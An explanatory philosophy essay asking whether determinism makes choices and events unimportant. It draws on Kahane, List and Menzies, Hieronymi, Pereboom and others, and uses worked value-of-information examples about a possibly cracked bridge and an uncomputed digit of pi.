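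One commenter on *Weak foundation of determinism analysis*, a post on an online forum, objected that having a point usually means making a difference, and that "there are no differences to be made under determinism". Another replied that if your decisions were different, their consequences would be different too. A defender of the objection answered that, under determinism, the other decision was never physically possible. The defender added that if determinism is false, an agent can choose between two possible futures, and called this "a much stronger sense" of making a difference.

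Hieronymi's *Making a Difference* (2011) states the complaint more forcefully on behalf of incompatibilists. Suppose someone is deciding whether to keep working towards her present goals or take a risky new opportunity. The future would be different if she decided differently. But incompatibilists reply that, under determinism, she would have decided differently only if the past had been different, and she can't change the past. On this view, she makes a difference only in the way a cog does to a vacuum cleaner, which wouldn't work without the cog even though nothing the machine does is up to the cog.

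### Value, effects and attention

People call something important because it is good or bad in itself, because it has large effects, or because they think it deserves attention. Determinism might threaten one of these meanings but not the others.

A child's pain is bad whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Determinism implies that, given the past and the laws of nature, the pain was going to happen, but this doesn't make it hurt any less. We can still call the pain bad even if that means comparing it with something better, because we can compare what happened with something that couldn't have happened. A year in which no child fell ill would have been better than last year, even if it couldn't have happened.

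Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, defines something's importance as how much difference it makes to the overall value of some domain, such as a career or a country, compared with other things in that domain. A careless remark to a client may be less bad in itself than a headache, but far more important to a career. Because importance is comparative, the playwright Ben Jonson would have been more important to English culture if Shakespeare had died young.

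Kahane allows two ways of measuring the difference that this definition mentions. The first is how much better or worse things would have been without the thing in question. The second is how much of the domain's actual value it accounts for, which avoids the objection because it doesn't require any alternative to what happened. Suppose a woman lives for 80 years worth 1 unit each, then has a final year of agony worth −60. Her life as a whole is worth 20, and the final year is easily the most important one in it. We can work this out without knowing whether she could have been spared the agony.

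Kahane uses a similar example to argue that something can be important without large effects, since the agony changes nothing about the earlier years. His example of Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his unpublished work, is less convincing. Kahane thinks the work would still have been important if Brod had destroyed it, but someone who thinks books are valuable only to readers would disagree.

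Large effects aren't enough for importance either. Kahane imagines a device that could change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. Its effects would be enormous, but it wouldn't matter to anyone where the planets went. For the same reason, Kahane rejects the common idea that people are unimportant because the universe is so big. If there is no life elsewhere, everything of value may be on Earth, however small Earth is. We can't infer from determinism how much value there is or where it is, just as we can't infer this from the size of the universe.

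Kahane also thinks that things merit attention in proportion to their importance. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019) defines importance as how much it is fitting to care about a thing, and explores the view that this depends on the thing's share of the world's total value. For example, it is fitting to care more about the refugee crisis than about Formula One. Determinism doesn't change these shares, so on this view it doesn't change how much it is fitting to care.

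Something can merit attention even if nobody is able to give it. A cry for help merits a response even if the only person nearby is deaf. If "ought" implies "can" in the strong sense, it may be false that a doctor who ignored a patient ought to have examined him, but his illness merited her attention even if she was unable to give it.

### Making a difference in a deterministic system

Someone deciding what to do usually cares most about the effects of her choice, so we still need to know whether a choice can make a causal difference if determinism is true. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, define difference-making specifically for deterministic systems. One thing makes a difference to another if it meets two conditions:

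1. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is present, so is the second.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is absent, so is the second.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and cures an illness only at 150 mg or above. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. List and Menzies ask what made the difference:

| Possible answer | Does everyone who fits it recover? | Does everyone else stay ill? |
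|---|---|---|
| She took more than 50 mg | No, 100 mg doesn't work | Yes |
| She took exactly 150 mg | Yes | No, 200 mg also works |
| She took at least 150 mg | Yes | Yes |

Only the last answer meets both conditions. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, although that dose was sufficient to cure her.

The exact state of the early universe is too specific in the same way, as in Taylor and Dennett's example of Kennedy's assassination. But the nurse's decision to report the wrong dose meets both conditions if, in situations like hers, the doctor hears about the error when she decides to report it and doesn't when she decides not to.

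In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) use the same definition to answer people who say that our brains, rather than our intentions, cause our actions. When boiling water breaks a flask, the exact motion of the molecules is sufficient to break it, but so are many other motions, so it is the boiling that makes the difference. Similarly, the exact state of someone's brain may be sufficient for her to raise her arm, but she would also have raised it if a slightly different brain state had produced the same intention. If a critic grouped together all the brain states that would produce this intention and said that being in one of them makes the difference, that would only add a second difference-maker, without ruling out the intention.

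An incompatibilist can accept all this and still say that the nurse had no real control. The cog meets both conditions too, since the vacuum cleaner works with it and doesn't work without it. The nurse decides differently only in situations where the past or the laws of nature are different, so the incompatibilist will deny that she could have brought one about.

Hieronymi replies that people can have more control than a cog without being undetermined causes of what they do. The paper calls this control autonomy, meaning the ability to bring about what you authentically want. Autonomy takes skills such as planning and learning from mistakes, and enough independence to question your own inclinations and other people's expectations. People have these abilities to different degrees, though cogs lack them entirely. The abilities don't seem to require determinism to be false.

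This distinguishes the nurse from the cog, but an incompatibilist can say it isn't the control they had in mind. Hieronymi suspects that nothing could give incompatibilists what they want, and compares them to people who think they must have immaterial souls to be persons. But Hieronymi admits that this suspicion is "wholly unsupported" as it stands.

We don't have to settle this dispute to decide whether the nurse's report is important. Suppose the cog is in a ventilator. It controls nothing, but it is important to the patient who can't breathe without it. Whether the nurse has the right kind of control may affect whether she deserves credit for reporting the error, but not how much the report matters to her patient.

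### What is an inspection worth?

Relevance is easier to measure. Suppose a traveller reaches a bridge that has a 10% chance of being cracked. She loses 100 if she crosses a cracked bridge and 5 if she takes a detour. Without more information, crossing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so she should take the detour.

Now suppose somebody can inspect the bridge and tell her for certain whether it is cracked. There is a 0.1 probability that it is, in which case she will take the detour at a cost of 5. Otherwise she will cross at no cost. Her expected cost is now 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 instead of 5, so the inspection is worth up to 4.5 to her. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Whether the bridge is cracked is already settled before the inspection, but the result is still relevant because what she should do depends on it.

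The value of the inspection varies with how likely she thinks a crack is:

| Chance of a crack | Lowest expected cost without inspection | Expected cost with inspection | Value of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

It is worth most at 5%, where crossing and taking the detour have the same expected loss, and nothing if she is already certain.

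An unreliable inspection can also be relevant. Suppose an inspector finds 80% of cracks and never reports a crack that isn't there. The traveller will take the detour if he reports a crack and cross if he doesn't. The probability that he reports one is 0.08, and the probability that he misses one and she loses 100 is 0.02. Her expected loss is therefore 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.4, and his inspection is worth 2.6.

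Other facts about the bridge are worth nothing to her. Its colour doesn't affect the chance of a crack. Learning that workers repaired it last year might lower the chance from 10% to 7%, but she should still take the detour. So information is relevant in this sense only if it might change what she should do. "Might" here describes what she knows, and doesn't require the bridge to have two possible futures.

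### A digit of pi

This is even clearer in mathematics. Suppose a game show contestant can either play or pay 5 to leave. Playing costs her 100 if a certain digit of pi is 7, and nothing otherwise. Nobody has computed this digit. The ten digits are about equally common in the computed part of pi, so she can reasonably give 7 a probability of 10%. Her problem then has the same numbers as the traveller's, and learning the digit is worth up to 4.5 to her. She should compute it if that costs 3, but pay to leave without computing it if it costs 6.

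The bridge might not have been cracked if the past had been different, but the digits of pi would be the same given any past and any laws of nature. If a fact could be relevant only when it really could have been otherwise, no mathematical fact would be relevant to anything, whether or not determinism was true, and an engineer would have no reason to check her arithmetic.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow the contestant to assign 10% to a digit of pi, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. It describes reasoners who already see everything that follows from what they know. People with limited computing power need probabilities for calculations they haven't done, and researchers are still working out which rules these probabilities should follow. This problem is about how to measure the contestant's uncertainty, and she would still be better off knowing the digit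 before she chose.

Laplace's intellect would gain nothing from learning the inspection's result or the digit, because it would already know both. The inspection's result would also be worthless to someone who wasn't going near the bridge. So the value of information depends on what an agent knows, can do and cares about.

This doesn't make relevance less real, or a matter of opinion. A warning about peanuts is relevant only to people who have an allergy or are cooking for someone who does, but it is a fact that those people need it. The traveller can also be wrong about what is relevant. If she pays somebody to find out the colour of the bridge because she wrongly thinks colour is a sign of cracks, she wastes her money.

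A fact can also bear on a decision without being worth finding out, because the agent may already know it. If Laplace's intellect had to get a cart across the river, it would already know about the crack, but the crack would still be its reason for sending the cart by the other road.

### Hope, achievement and self-worth

Determinism may still take away other things people care about. In a passage that Peped's *Extract 9* reprints, the philosopher Ted Honderich describes a hope for an open future, "a future we can make for ourselves", which is incompatible with determinism. He asks readers to imagine coming to believe determinism fully. He thinks they would almost certainly feel dismay, and that this hope would collapse.

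Achievement raises a similar worry. If the nurse is honest only because of her upbringing, she may wonder whether she should be proud of reporting the error. Saul Smilansky worries about what would happen if many people thought this way. Uschanov (2001), in *Determinism, Self-Reference and Morality*, quotes his view that a society that accepted determinism would be unlikely to keep "the appropriate seriousness of moral attitude" or its confidence in its basic practices. Uschanov replies with examples of determinists who cared a great deal about politics and morality, such as Spinoza and Baron d'Holbach. These examples show that a person can be both a determinist and morally serious, but they don't show how a whole society would react.

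Pereboom thinks that most of what matters to us would survive. According to Caruso's (2014) summary of Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, someone who hopes to succeed in a project and does so has achieved something, even if she isn't responsible for it in the way that deserving praise requires. Pereboom concedes that it is an achievement in a slightly weaker sense than we usually suppose.

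He also points out that people value themselves partly for things they didn't choose, such as intelligence or athletic ability. Many people believe they have good character largely because their parents raised them well. This seldom upsets them, and they often feel lucky and grateful. The example is persuasive, but someone who worked hard to overcome a bad upbringing may find it less comforting. She may value her character because it seems to be her own doing.

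Hope depends partly on what we don't know. Suppose a man has a fear that may keep him from doing something he has always wanted to do. As long as he doesn't know that the fear will stop him, he can reasonably hope that some other part of his character will help him overcome it. He would lose this hope if he learned for certain that he was going to fail. But a reliable prediction of failure would be just as discouraging if determinism were false.

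Fischer suggests a different consolation. He accepts that we may not be able to make the kind of difference that incompatibilists want, but thinks that people who act for their own reasons can still "make a statement", as an artist does. Hieronymi objects that Fischer concedes too much, because people plainly do make a difference. Fischer and Hieronymi partly mean different things by "making a difference". The nurse's report makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense, while Fischer gives up the power to choose between futures that are both open, given the actual past.

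Even if we lack that power, determinism may not be the reason. Galen Strawson argues in *Consciousness, free will, and the unimportance of determinism* that determinism threatens vital parts of how we ordinarily see ourselves, but that the threat would not be usefully smaller if determinism were false. This is plausible. If a random event in the nurse's brain had tipped her towards reporting the error, she would have no more reason to be proud than if her upbringing had. So to keep Honderich's open future, we would need both gaps in the laws of nature and control over what happened in them.

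Kahane argues in *Importance, Fame, And Death* that the importance that satisfies people's concern for their lives to matter comes from a positive impact and reflects their agency. An incompatibilist may say that nothing reflects our agency if determinism is true. But the nurse's report reflects her concern for her patient, and she would have acted differently if she had cared less. That seems to provide most of what people want when they want their lives to matter, though it isn't enough for those who want to be the ultimate source of what they are.

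### "So we should stop caring"

Someone who still thinks determinism makes everything unimportant may conclude that we should stop caring about what happens. But that conclusion is itself a norm, so if determinism makes norms pointless, it makes this one pointless too.

Uschanov, a hard determinist, develops this reply with an example. Charles persuades Diana that determinism is true, then sees her scolding a boy for bouncing a basketball outside her window while she was trying to nap. Charles tells her not to, because nobody acts freely. Diana answers that in that case she isn't free to choose whether to scold him. Similarly, if a thief tells a judge that he couldn't help stealing, the judge can reply that he can't help convicting him. Uschanov mentions a real judge, the British Buddhist Christmas Humphreys, who believed that karma had made him a prosecutor just as it had led criminals to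 commit crimes.

The reply works against anyone who uses determinism to excuse one person and criticise another. But it doesn't show that Diana was right to scold the boy, or that the judge should send the thief to prison. If neither the judge nor the thief could help what he did, that excuses the judge as much as the thief, but it doesn't justify what either did. And a judge who hasn't decided on a sentence can't choose one by noting that his choice is already determined. He needs a reason to prefer one sentence to another, such as its effects on the thief and other people.

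*Weak foundation of determinism analysis* overlooks this when it discusses whether we should prosecute criminals. According to the post, criminals will go on committing crimes and we will go on condemning them, because if we could change how we act, it "would not be determinism". But people in a deterministic world can change how they act, and a good argument may cause the change. A country can abolish the death penalty after a long debate without breaking any laws of nature. Determinism rules out only a departure from what the past and the laws of nature produce, which may well include reform.

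The reply also doesn't work against someone who says that nothing is important, without telling anyone what to do about it. That claim isn't a norm, so it doesn't undermine itself. We have to answer it by pointing to things that are important, such as the child's pain.

A hard determinist might avoid the charge of inconsistency by using Pereboom's "ought" of recommendation. It can make sense to recommend giving up an attitude. For example, Pereboom thinks we would be better off if we felt less resentment, because it often damages relationships and fails to help the people we direct it at. But this recommendation assumes that it is bad when people hurt each other. Anyone who recommends that we stop caring about *everything* has to claim that it would be better if we did, and if that is true, at least one thing is worth caring about.
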